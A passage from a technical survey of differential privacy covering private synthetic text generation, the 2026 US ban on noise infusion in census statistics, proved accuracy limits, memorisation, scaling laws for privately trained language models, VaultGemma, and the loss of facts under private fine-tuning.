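Each private text has one vote per round, so the noise is the same size however many texts there are. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and there are 1,000 samples, a million private texts give each sample 1,000 votes on average, but 2,000 texts give it only two, which is too few to distinguish from the noise. *PCEvolve* (2025) describes how Private Evolution also gets worse on images when private data are scarce.

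Private Evolution is also limited to selecting from what the model already writes. *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the votes to train the generator. It scores every sample by its similarity to each private text, caps these scores at a fixed limit, and uses their noisy average as the reward in reinforcement learning. The generator learns from these rewards without processing any private text.

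Xu and colleagues compared these methods with DP-SGD by training two small language models, GPT-2 and BERT-Small, to predict the next token. DP-SGD trained the models directly on 2,000 private texts (700 for the meeting transcripts), and the other methods supplied the same number of synthetic texts for training. The table gives the accuracy at ε = 1, with GPT-2 first and BERT-Small second.

| Private texts | DP-SGD | Unmodified generator | Private Evolution | DP-RFT |
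|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts (PubMed) | 41.6% / 6% | 33.0% / 16.9% | 34.6% / 13.7% | 36.8% / 16.8% |
| BBC news | 39.3% / 6.9% | 33.5% / 13.1% | 32.3% / 10.0% | 33.9% / 13.5% |
| Chatbot conversations (WildChat) | 47.1% / 5.3% | 33.0% / 5.2% | 43.5% / 13.6% | 45.0% / 13.9% |
| Meeting transcripts (QMSum) | 42.1% / 8.0% | 24.0% / 3.9% | 34.0% / 7.6% | 33.4% / 11.1% |

DP-SGD was best on all four datasets for GPT-2, which could already predict the next token. BERT-Small was originally trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides, so it had much more to learn, and it could not learn this with DP-SGD from so few noisy examples. DP-SGD did better when Xu and colleagues used the full datasets.

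Synthetic data can also beat DP-SGD without carrying any information from the private data. On the medical abstracts, BERT-Small did slightly better with text from the unmodified generator, which had no access to the private data, than with text from DP-RFT, so the advantage over DP-SGD came from the generator's earlier training. Still, a data holder who cannot let any model process the raw texts cannot use DP-SGD, and DP-RFT was usually better than Private Evolution.

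### Synthetic text and new facts

A hospital or company usually wants to share its texts because they contain something that public models do not know. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether DP synthetic text passes on such knowledge. It uses two collections of about 200,000 texts each, one describing invented creatures and the other containing news published after the models' training. At least about 200 texts support the answer to each test question. The same model, Gemma 3, generates the synthetic text and learns from it, so that a stronger generator cannot pass on its own knowledge. The results below are for the four-billion-parameter version.

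| Training data | Correct answers, creatures | Correct answers, news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Original texts | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic texts without DP | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic texts, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic texts, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

At ε = 10, training on the synthetic news made the model worse than not training it at all. Liu and colleagues also tested Private Evolution with a one-billion-parameter model at ε = 10, and it did no better than an untrained model on either collection. This was almost inevitable, because Private Evolution uses the private texts to select among texts the model generates, and a model that has never seen a creature's name will not generate it.

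DP allows a model to learn these facts. By group privacy, ε = 10 for one record gives ε = 2,000 for 200 records, which is practically no limit, so the failure comes from the methods. Liu and colleagues also trained a model directly on the original texts with DP-SGD, and it did only slightly better, so most of the loss happens before synthetic text is sampled. They suggest that clipping is partly responsible, because rare names and numbers produce large gradients.

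Common quality measures can miss this failure. On the creature texts, a score for overall similarity to the originals fell only from 0.83 without privacy to 0.73 at ε = 10, although the synthetic texts had lost most of the facts while keeping the style and topics.

*Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (Pang, Xiao and colleagues, October 2026) proposed adding the noise to embeddings. A DP algorithm groups the private texts' embeddings into clusters and releases a noisy summary of each cluster. A diffusion language model, which fills in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, then generates text whose embedding is close to one of these summaries. On two datasets, the synthetic text resembled the originals more closely and was more useful for later tasks than text from Private Evolution or DP-SGD fine-tuning. But an embedding captures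 topic and tone more easily than a list of new facts, so the method may not do well on Liu and colleagues' test.

### Synthetic data as an aid to DP-SGD

Synthetic texts can also reduce the noise in DP-SGD. In a model with a million parameters, the noise has a million dimensions. If the gradients of 200 synthetic texts cover most of the directions that private gradients take, a developer can approximate the private gradient as a weighted sum of those 200 and add noise in only 200 dimensions. With the same noise in each dimension, the length of the noise vector falls from 1,000σ to about 14σ (for C = 1).

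Earlier methods of this kind fixed the set of directions before training, although the useful directions change as the model learns. PE-SGD updates the set during training with a version of Private Evolution. In *PE-SGD*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that the method outperforms DP-SGD, particularly when private data are scarce and ε is small. With plenty of data, large batches already reduce the noise, so the method helps less.

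DPRefine, from Ngong, Near and Mireshghallah's *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Model Initialization and Self-Distillation* (2025), trains a model on synthetic data before and after DP-SGD. First, a small public model generates pairs of texts, such as a passage and its summary. The method discards pairs that fail checks of grammar, meaning or length, and trains a larger model on the rest. It then trains this larger model on private data with DP-SGD. Finally, the larger model generates new pairs and is trained on those that pass the same checks. Only the DP-SGD phase uses private records, so the other two add no privacy loss.

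Ngong and colleagues tested DPRefine at ε = 8 on summarizing news (XSum) and medical articles (PubMed) and on paraphrasing news sentences (MRPC). GPT-4 preferred DPRefine's output to that of plain DP-SGD in 78% of comparisons. The researchers also checked 50 outputs per dataset by hand. On the medical articles, 92% of the DP-SGD outputs had spelling mistakes, compared with 10% for DPRefine.

Plain DP-SGD, however, scored higher on word overlap with human-written answers, both for news summaries (19.4 against 17.7) and for paraphrases (52.4 against 42.5). The paraphrase scores are misleading, because the DP-SGD model copied its input in 52% of the outputs checked, and copying every input would have scored 62.1. Ngong and colleagues probably also weakened the DP-SGD baseline by training with batches of only four examples.

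### Noise in the US census

The US Census Bureau publishes detailed counts for small areas, but the law forbids it to publish anything that identifies a person's answers. From 1990, the Bureau protected census tables by swapping some records between places. It later tested this protection by attacking its own 2010 tables. According to The Markup, it reconstructed the location, sex, age and ethnicity of 46% of the population, and re-identified more than 52 million people by linking these records to commercial databases. The Federation of American Scientists reports that JASON, a panel of scientific advisers to the US government, put the risk of re-identification at about 10,000 times the earlier estimate.

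The Bureau therefore used DP for the 2020 census. It kept state population totals exact and added noise to more detailed tables. In June 2021, it announced ε = 17.14 for the population data used to redraw electoral districts. At that value, an observer's odds on a guess about a person could in principle grow 28 million-fold, so the formal guarantee is very weak, although protection against particular inferences can be much stronger. Many states and civil rights groups still complained that the noise had made the data worse, especially for minorities. An error of five people matters far more in a group of 50 than in a town of 5,000.

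On 4 June 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned "noise infusion", which it defines as adding random values to entries in a dataset. The ban, set out in *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26, 2026), covers statistical products from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must instead prefer coarsening, which means rounding, grouping or publishing ranges. They may suppress figures only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat the accuracy or usability of a product.

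The order rules out DP, however little noise an agency might add. A fixed rule such as rounding always gives the same output for the same data. If one extra person turns a count of 14 into 15, the figure rounded to the nearest ten changes from 10 to 20, so the probability of publishing "20" goes from zero to one, which no useful ε and δ allow.

The order's stated reason is that the department's primary objective is to give the public accurate and objective information. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) adds that noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and trustworthy. Neither document estimates the size of the errors or compares them with the detail that coarsening will remove.

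A month later, Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, argued that the order would lead to less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. Six other researchers signed the post, including John Abowd, who had led the move to DP as the Bureau's chief scientist. Their main example is a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid publishing any single company's workforce, the Bureau releases only totals for pairs of companies. With invented numbers, these could be:

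- 50 employees at the two companies in South Bend
- 42 at the two breweries
- 32 at the two publicly owned companies, which are North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler

Adding the last two totals counts North Bend's brewery twice and each South Bend company once. Subtracting South Bend's total of 50 leaves 24, so North Bend's brewery has 12 employees. South Bend's brewery must then have 30 and its bottler 20. The fourth company's number of employees then follows from the total for North Bend.

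Rounding, which the order also allows, would blur the result. If the Bureau rounded each total to the nearest ten, the answer for North Bend's brewery could be off by up to 7.5 employees. But rounding has no equivalent of DP's composition rules, which limit what many overlapping tables can reveal together. Privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines made a similar point a week after the order in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, where he argues that removing tools does not remove the underlying trade-off.

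Dwork and the other signatories also attribute the order to politics. They quote the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, which objected that DP makes it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asks about citizenship. The order does not mention citizenship.

The Bureau interprets the ban as covering swapping and synthetic data as well as DP. The ban applies only to new products. The American Community Survey, a large annual survey, will not fully comply until 2029. Statistics on workers and employers that rely on state records will keep their noise for now, because about a dozen states require it in their data-sharing agreements, according to the Data Foundation's *Accuracy, Access and Confidentiality*. Most economic indicators already use suppression and will not change.

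The ban has already disrupted publication. Quinterno (2026) reported for North Carolina's state budget office, in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, that by 1 September 2026 the Bureau had indefinitely delayed the survey's one-year data for 2025. The Bureau plans to publish trial tables for the 2030 census in mid-2027, which should give data users a first chance to see how much local detail coarsening removes.

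## Proved limits on accuracy under privacy

Some of the accuracy loss under differential privacy comes from the particular method used, and a better method may avoid it. Researchers have proved that the rest is unavoidable for any differentially private algorithm, however long it runs.

The simplest case is the mean of n numbers between 0 and 1, where n is public. Replacing one number changes the mean by at most 1/n, so the Laplace mechanism adds noise with an average size of 1/(nε). The numbers are usually a sample whose mean already differs from the population's mean, typically by up to 1/(2√n).

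With 10,000 people and ε = 1, the privacy error is about 0.0001 and the sampling error is up to 0.005, or 50 times larger. Eight extra people would make up for the privacy noise. With 100 people and ε = 0.1, the privacy error is 0.1 and the sampling error is at most 0.05. Matching the accuracy that 100 people give without privacy would then take about 337 people. When the sampling error is at its maximum, the two errors are equal at n = 4/ε², which is 4 people at ε = 1 and 400 at ε = 0.1. If the numbers cluster tightly, the sampling error is smaller, so it takes more people for the privacy error to fall below it. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the errors are equal at 400/ε² people.

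No other private mechanism can estimate a mean much more accurately than one that adds Laplace noise. Suppose two datasets of 100 people are identical except that ten zeros in the first are ones in the second, so their means differ by 0.1. With ε = 0.1, group privacy implies that the probability of any output differs by a factor of at most e between the two. If an algorithm's answer is on the correct side of the midpoint between the means at least 73% of the time for the first dataset, it must be on the wrong side at least 27% of the time for the second. So on at least one of the datasets, the error is 0.05 or more with probability at least 27%.

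Chaudhuri and Hsu (2012), in *Convergence Rates for Differentially Private Statistical Estimation*, proved a general version of this limit for random samples, which also allows a small δ. Such proofs always need at least two possible populations, because an algorithm that ignores the data and always answers 0.5 is perfectly private and is exactly right if the true mean is 0.5.

### How dimension raises the cost

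Suppose the analyst wants the averages of d yes-or-no attributes instead of one. One person can change every average by 1/n, so the list of averages can move a straight-line distance of √d/n. The Gaussian noise on each average therefore grows with √d, while the sampling error of each average stays the same.

Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013), in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, proved that this growth is unavoidable. Estimating all d averages to within 1/3 takes data from about log d people without privacy, about √d under approximate DP (δ > 0), and about d under pure DP. For a million attributes, ignoring constant factors, that is 14, 1,000 and 1,000,000 people.

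The same √d appears when training a model. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied convex problems, such as logistic regression, in which the loss has no misleading local minima. They assumed that the parameters lie in a region of diameter 1 and that moving them by some distance changes each example's loss by at most that distance. For a model with d parameters, the best private algorithm can then have an average training loss that exceeds the minimum by about

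√d/(nε).

Under pure DP, the excess is d/(nε). For positive δ, a noisy form of stochastic gradient descent achieves the bound up to logarithmic factors, so worst-case accuracy can improve only by those factors. The hardest examples in the proof use a linear loss, and the best parameters point in the direction of the data's mean. An algorithm that trained this model more accurately than the bound allows would also estimate the mean more accurately than is possible under privacy.

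On new data, sampling adds a further error of about 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. With a million examples and ε = 1, the sampling error is 0.001, and the privacy error is 0.0001 for a model with 10,000 parameters and 0.01 for one with 100 million. The privacy error becomes the larger of the two once the number of parameters, d, exceeds nε².

Many problems are easier than the worst case. If the loss curves upwards strongly enough in every direction, the excess training loss falls to about d/(n²ε²), the square of the general bound. Neural network losses are not convex, so these formulas do not directly predict the accuracy of neural networks.

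### Why accurate answers identify people

The proof for d averages uses fingerprinting codes, which Boneh and Shaw invented to trace pirated copies of files. The distributor hides a different string of bits in each copy. Several buyers may combine their copies to disguise the source, but wherever all their copies have the same bit, the pirated copy has it too. With a well-designed code, this is enough to identify at least one of these buyers.

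Suppose that each person's record is one of these strings, and that an algorithm publishes the average of every column to within 1/3. If every record has a 1 in some column, the published average is at least 2/3 and rounds to 1, and a column of all 0s likewise rounds to 0. The rounded answers therefore work like a pirated copy and identify someone in the database, which DP forbids. The best codes for n people need about n² bits, so with d columns, accuracy and privacy are compatible only if n is at least about √d.

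Exact averages can reveal whether someone is in a dataset. Suppose the dataset covers 100 people and 10,000 attributes, each true of half the population. To test whether Alice is in it, an attacker subtracts one half from the published average and from Alice's value for each attribute, multiplies the two differences, and adds up the products. The total is about 25 if Alice is in the data, because her values make up a hundredth of every average. Otherwise it is near zero, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The attack on published genome frequencies relies on the same effect.

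Hiding Alice's contribution at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 5 to every average, which would make the averages useless because they lie between 0 and 1. An algorithm that already knew the population's averages could publish those instead and reveal nothing about Alice. The general proof rules this out by choosing the population's averages at random, so an accurate algorithm has to get its information from the records.

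*On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, 2025) considers learners that use no more data than necessary and whose error is smaller than the best DP error by more than a logarithmic factor. It proves that, for some convex problems, an attacker can use the output of any such learner to recognise a constant fraction of the training examples, with few false alarms.

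### Rules that cannot be learned privately

Some tasks that are easy without privacy are impossible with it. Suppose a drug works for everyone whose reading on some test is above an unknown cutoff. A learner sees some patients' readings and outcomes, and must find a cutoff that correctly predicts the outcome for most new patients. Without privacy, it can pick any value between the highest reading among patients who didn't respond and the lowest among those who did. The number of patients needed depends only on the desired accuracy, not on how many readings are possible.

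Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018), in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*, proved that if infinitely many readings are possible, no algorithm can learn thresholds on those readings under DP, even with a small positive δ. They showed that for any learner, there is a large set of possible readings on which its predictions depend essentially only on the order of the examples, not their values. On this set, the point where the predictions switch from "no" to "yes" moves with one particular patient's reading. The output therefore helps reveal where that reading lies, but DP requires nearly the same output wherever it lies. With a fixed number of patients, both can hold only for a limited number of positions, and an infinite line has more positions than any such limit.

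This impossibility matters little in practice. For n possible readings, the lower bound on the number of patients is proportional to log* n, the number of times one must take the logarithm to reach 1 or less. A 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible values, and log* of that is 5. Pure DP requires more patients, because the number grows with log n rather than log* n.

The theorem matters more for what it shows about learning in general. In online learning, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts each answer before seeing it. The Littlestone dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force even the best learner to make while keeping all the answers consistent with some rule in the class. With 1,024 possible thresholds, the adversary can force 10 mistakes by repeatedly asking about the middle of the remaining range and declaring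 each prediction wrong, which halves the range each time. On an infinite line, the adversary can force an unlimited number of mistakes.

Alon and colleagues proved that every privately learnable class has a finite Littlestone dimension. Bun, Livni and Moran proved the converse in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020). Together, these results show that a class of yes-or-no rules is learnable under approximate DP exactly when it is learnable online. The proof of the converse uses the fact that a class with finite Littlestone dimension has a stable learner, meaning one with a reasonable chance of producing exactly the same rule from different samples. A developer can therefore run this learner on many separate groups of records and choose a rule by noisy vote, as PATE does with labels.

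The first version of this method needed a number of examples that was doubly exponential in L. In October 2026, *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan) reduced this to about L log L. Many researchers hoped that classes with a small VC dimension would need far fewer examples. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class's rules can label in every possible way, and without privacy, the number of examples needed is proportional to it. For classes with a VC dimension of 1, such as thresholds, *An Õptimal Differentially Private Learner for Concept Classes with VC Dimension 1* (2025) had already given a nearly optimal private learner. The number of examples it needs grows only with log* L.

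A month after Moran and Yan's result, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) showed in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* that it does not extend even to VC dimension 2. Some classes of that dimension need about L log L examples under DP, but only a constant number without it.

Their proof starts with a puzzle. There are m hidden sets of words, each contained in the next. Each example names one of the sets at random, and the task is to name any word in the largest. Without privacy, one example is enough, because every word in the named set is also in the largest. A private algorithm cannot rely so heavily on one example:

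1. With n examples, each set is named about n/m times.
2. Without the examples that name a particular set, the chance of naming a word that first appears in that set is at most 1/(m+1)⁴.
3. By group privacy at ε = 1, those n/m examples can raise this chance by a factor of roughly e^(n/m).
4. There are m sets, so the total chance of success is small unless n/m is at least about 3 ln m.

The algorithm therefore needs on the order of m log m examples. Stemmer and Tsfadia build a class of rules with Littlestone dimension m + 2, and any accurate private learner for this class would also solve the puzzle.

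Even when a class is impossible to learn privately, a learner need not expose most of the people in the data. Voitovych and colleagues show that thresholds can be learned so that an attacker can recognise at most a constant number of training examples, however large the dataset. The simple learner above, for instance, depends only on the two readings closest to the cutoff.

Afzali, Ashtiani and colleagues (2026) proved in *Actually, All Learnable Distribution Classes Are Privately Learnable* that, unlike with yes-or-no rules, privacy never makes learning a probability distribution impossible if ordinary learners can reach any desired accuracy. AI models found the first proofs, for countable sets of outcomes, and the researchers extended them to the general case. The method learns a distribution from each of several groups of records, then uses the same random numbers to draw artificial data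 from each distribution. Similar distributions usually produce identical artificial data, so the algorithm can privately release the most common result. If an ordinary learner needs about 1/α² records for an error of α, the proved bound for the private learner is about 1/α⁴, multiplied by log(1/δ)/ε and a large constant.

### Computing time and memory

These results concern the number of records needed, not computing time. For example, Moran and Yan's method learns a d-dimensional subspace from a number of records proportional to d, but they do not show that it runs in a reasonable time. Earlier methods that run in a reasonable time need about d² records.

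Some tasks may have no fast algorithm that is as accurate as the best slow one. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, studied how accurately a pure DP algorithm can reproduce the mean of n samples from a d-dimensional Gaussian. With unlimited running time, the error is about d/(nε). Their fast algorithm adds an error of about d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2) n^(3/4)). With d = 1,000, n = 100,000 and ε = 1, and ignoring constants, the two errors are 0.01 and 0.03. The sampling error is 0.1, so even the fast algorithm adds little to the total here.

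Chen and colleagues also argue that no fast algorithm can avoid the additional error if its failure probability must be exponentially small in d. This argument relies on the low-degree heuristic, an unproved but widely used assumption about which problems are hard for fast algorithms.

Privacy can also require more memory. In *Keeping a Secret Requires a Good Memory*, Epasto, Lyu and Manurangsi (2026) consider a service that keeps a running count of its active users as they come and go. Without privacy, an approximate count needs very little memory, however long the service runs. A standard method for user-level DP stops counting a user's changes after some limit, so it has to remember who has reached the limit. Epasto and colleagues prove that for certain levels of accuracy, every private algorithm needs a similar amount of memory, about T^(1/3) bits for T changes. The gap between private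 and non-private counting is exponential in theory, but for a trillion changes, T^(1/3) bits is only about a kilobyte, ignoring constant factors.

### Rare cases and memorisation

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) proposed another limit, which applies even when the dataset is large. It defines a model as memorising an example's label if the model predicts the label correctly after training with that example but probably would not have without it. DP directly limits how much including one example can change the probability of a correct prediction.

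The argument is that many datasets have a long tail of rare cases. Suppose a model learns to name birds from 10,000 photos, and 2,000 rare species each appear in 1 of every 10,000 photos on average, which is a fifth of all photos in total. About 736 of these species will appear exactly once in the training data. Those 736 will make up 7.4% of future photos, and a model that cannot learn a species from a single photo will get most of them wrong.

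If a species appears in only one training photo, and the model would guess it correctly 0.1% of the time without that photo, then at ε = 1 the photo can raise this to at most about 0.27%. By group privacy, with seven photos of the species the limit exceeds 100% and no longer restricts accuracy. The same is true of a single photo at ε = 7, so this argument does not rule out memorisation at the higher values of ε common in practice.

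The argument requires that rare cases make up a substantial share of the data and that the model cannot learn them otherwise. A model that has already been trained on public photos of the species, or can infer the name from related birds, needs to memorise less. The argument also requires most labels to be correct. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, a learner cannot distinguish a mislabelled example from a useful rare one, so it memorises both, and some memorised examples do not noticeably help with any test case.

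Feldman and Zhang tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) by estimating how much each training image affected a network's predictions. The networks memorised outliers and mislabelled images, but also images that made them significantly more accurate on similar-looking test images. This is good evidence that some memorisation is useful in image classification, and it suggests that preventing memorisation hurts accuracy most for groups with few examples. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

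The theory explains much less about language models that repeat their training text, because it concerns labels that a model sees once, and language models are most likely to repeat text that occurs many times. It also does not explain why DP training lost the facts about the creatures Liu and colleagues invented, because those facts also appeared many times.

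## Accuracy lost in privately trained language models

Researchers have to measure how well a language model performs when trained with differential privacy, because the proved limits do not predict it. Performance depends heavily on how the developer divides the computing power, since the settings that work best without privacy work badly with it.

### Scaling laws under privacy

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, from the resources used to train it. Developers use such laws to plan a large training run from many small ones. Without privacy, the predicted loss depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds ε and the number of people in the data.

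They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and many different levels of noise. From the results, they fitted a function that predicts the loss from the number of parameters, the number of training steps and the noise-batch ratio, which is the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient. Standard privacy accounting gives this ratio for any ε, number of people, batch size and number of steps. The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is about

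6 × parameters × batch size × tokens per example × steps.

For any computing budget, one can therefore list the affordable combinations and pick the one with the lowest predicted loss.

For the same amount of computation, the best model with DP is much smaller and trains on far more text, in much larger batches. At 10²² operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters with DP and about 10 billion without it. This fits how DP-SGD works, since extra parameters add noise and larger batches dilute it. As ε rises, the best model becomes slightly larger and trains with slightly smaller batches and more steps. However, even at ε = 1,000, which offers practically no formal protection, the best ratio of text to parameters is closer to the ratio at ε = 1 than to the ratio without DP.

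Suppose a company has one text of 512 tokens from each of 100 million people and chooses ε = 4. According to McKenna and colleagues' results, it should train a model with 330 million parameters for 49,000 steps, using batches of 880,000 texts, for a total of 4.4 × 10²² operations. Training uses each person's text about 430 times and processes 22 trillion tokens, or 67,000 per parameter. A common rule for training without privacy is 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, the same number of operations would train a model with about 19 billion parameters, nearly 60 times as many.

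More computing power would barely improve the private model. Without DP, extra computing power keeps helping even at very large scales, but with DP it stops helping at a point that depends on ε and the number of people. The table shows the best settings at that point for four cases.

| People | ε | Parameters | Batch size | Steps | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4 | 49 million | 220,000 | 11,000 | 2.81 |
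| 100 million | 1 | 130 million | 220,000 | 58,000 | 2.26 |
| 100 million | 4 | 330 million | 880,000 | 49,000 | 1.66 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 330 million | 880,000 | 94,000 | 1.36 |

The model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 6% at a loss of 2.81 and about 26% at a loss of 1.36. With ten times as many people, the company in the example could lower ε from 4 to 1 and still get a better model.

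The results for these large batches are extrapolated from the main experiments, which all used batches of 1,024. McKenna and colleagues assumed that batch size matters only through the noise-batch ratio. When they tested this with batches of 128 to 8,192, smaller batches sometimes gave a lower loss at the same ratio, which they could not explain. The two largest batch sizes gave similar results, which is more reassuring for the extrapolation.

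The table may also understate the best model size. It recommends 330 million parameters for almost every larger budget, which suggests that the range of models tested limited the recommendation. The paper's conclusion recommends a billion parameters for data from a billion people at an ε of about 10.

### VaultGemma

Google used a refined version of the scaling laws to choose the training settings for VaultGemma, its one-billion-parameter model, including the very large batches. The *VaultGemma* report states that the final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

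Training used the same data as Google's earlier Gemma 2 27B, 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. It processed about 53 trillion tokens, equivalent to four passes through the data.

The guarantee is ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also included some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For a short document that appears in seven sequences, group privacy gives a weaker guarantee of ε = 14, with δ rising to about 0.001.

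According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, if a fact occurs in only one training sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". At ε = 2, one sequence can make an answer up to about 7.4 times as likely, so if the model would otherwise produce someone's phone number once in a million attempts, it would still do so less than once in 100,000. Facts that occur in many sequences have much weaker protection, and the model can learn them.

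The report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size trained without DP, and with GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder science questions (ARC-C) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| Easier science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
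| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. This slightly overstates the performance of its privately trained model, VaultGemma, which did worse than the older, non-private GPT-2 XL on three of the six tests they share. On the harder science questions, VaultGemma scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Its largest gap with the non-private Gemma 3 was on trivia, which depends most on knowing particular facts.

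In return, VaultGemma showed no sign of memorising its training text. Google's researchers took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even when they allowed for differences of up to 10%. All the Gemma models trained without DP reproduced some passages. VaultGemma used the older training methods of Gemma 2, so newer methods do not explain the result. Other prompts might still extract training text.

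No developer appears to have released a larger model pre-trained with DP since VaultGemma came out in September 2025. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still used VaultGemma as its example of a model pre-trained this way. Google has shifted its attention towards fine-tuning, the subject of *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a June 2026 talk by Sinha, McKenna and colleagues.

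### Private training and false statements

Privately trained models often make something up when they have failed to learn a fact, rather than leaving it out. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* using GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose training data contain nothing from after 2020. They fine-tuned it on 124 newer Wikipedia articles about AI and 231 about science, mixed with 20,000 other articles to make the dataset large enough for DP.

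The researchers then gave the model an article's title and had it write the text. A second language model split this text into individual claims and checked each one against the real article. The factuality score is the percentage of claims that the real article supports.

| Version of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
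| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Without DP, fine-tuning raised the score by 4.8 points on the AI articles and 4.0 on the science articles. At ε = 16, the gains were only 0.9 and 1.5 points, so DP removed most of the benefit. At ε = 8, the score on the AI articles fell slightly below its starting point, although Ramesh and colleagues note that this could be due to chance. The model may already have known something about many of the scientific topics, but it could not have known about AI products that did not exist when it was trained.

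Models fine-tuned with DP scored significantly lower than models fine-tuned without it in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, ε = 16 on the AI articles, the difference was significant in a test that counted every generated text as a separate observation, but not in one that compared the models topic by topic. The topic-level test is more trustworthy because texts on the same topic are not independent. The strength of the privacy guarantee is unclear, since the paper describes the unit of privacy as a 512-token sequence in some places and as a whole document in another.

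Five computer science graduate students also rated claims from the AI articles. The researchers chose 15 topics on which both the non-private model and the one at ε = 16 had scored at least 50%, and 15 on which both had scored less. In the higher-scoring group, the average truth rating fell from 0.51 without DP to 0.43 with it, and the share of claims supported by the article fell from 54% to 32%. In the lower-scoring group, the truth ratings were almost equal, at 0.18 and 0.17, but the share of supported claims fell from 19% to 9%. The students often disagreed with the software about whether an article supported a claim, so the exact scores are uncertain, but both sets of ratings showed more unsupported claims with DP.

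For example, when asked to write about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, the non-private model correctly called it a model but invented a use for it in chemistry. Both private versions described a video game, and one repeatedly named a fictitious company as the game's developer. Such text can still read well, and the private models often had better scores for perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. As with the synthetic texts about invented creatures, a general measure of quality did not reflect the loss of facts.

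Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise causes false statements by flattening the model's predictions. The private models spread their probability over more possible next tokens, and on the new articles they also ranked those tokens differently. On older Wikipedia articles, which GPT-J had seen in pre-training, the ranking hardly changed and factuality did not fall significantly. Private fine-tuning therefore seems to hinder learning new facts without damaging old knowledge. These measurements do not prove that the flatter predictions cause the errors.

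To find out how often a fact must appear, the researchers trained the much smaller GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, making 15 passes through the data. Without DP, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, the model did not learn even facts that frequent. These thresholds are rough because there were only five facts at each frequency. By group privacy, DP itself would allow the model to learn such frequent facts, so the obstacle is again the training method.

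VaultGemma also made more false statements than Google's non-private models. It scored 43.2% on the AI articles and 39.5% on the science articles. Gemma 3 1B scored 51.9% and 50.4%, and Gemma 2 2B scored 49.4% and 50.3%.

These gaps do not isolate the effect of privacy, because no non-private model matches VaultGemma in both size and training data. Gemma 3 1B is about the same size but was trained on different data, and Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same data mixture but has about twice as many parameters. The GPT-J experiment is better evidence because every run started from the same model and used the same articles, though some training settings, such as the batch size, differed.

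### Unequal losses across groups

Average accuracy can hide much larger losses for some groups of people. Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2019 that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that loses more accuracy for women than for men.

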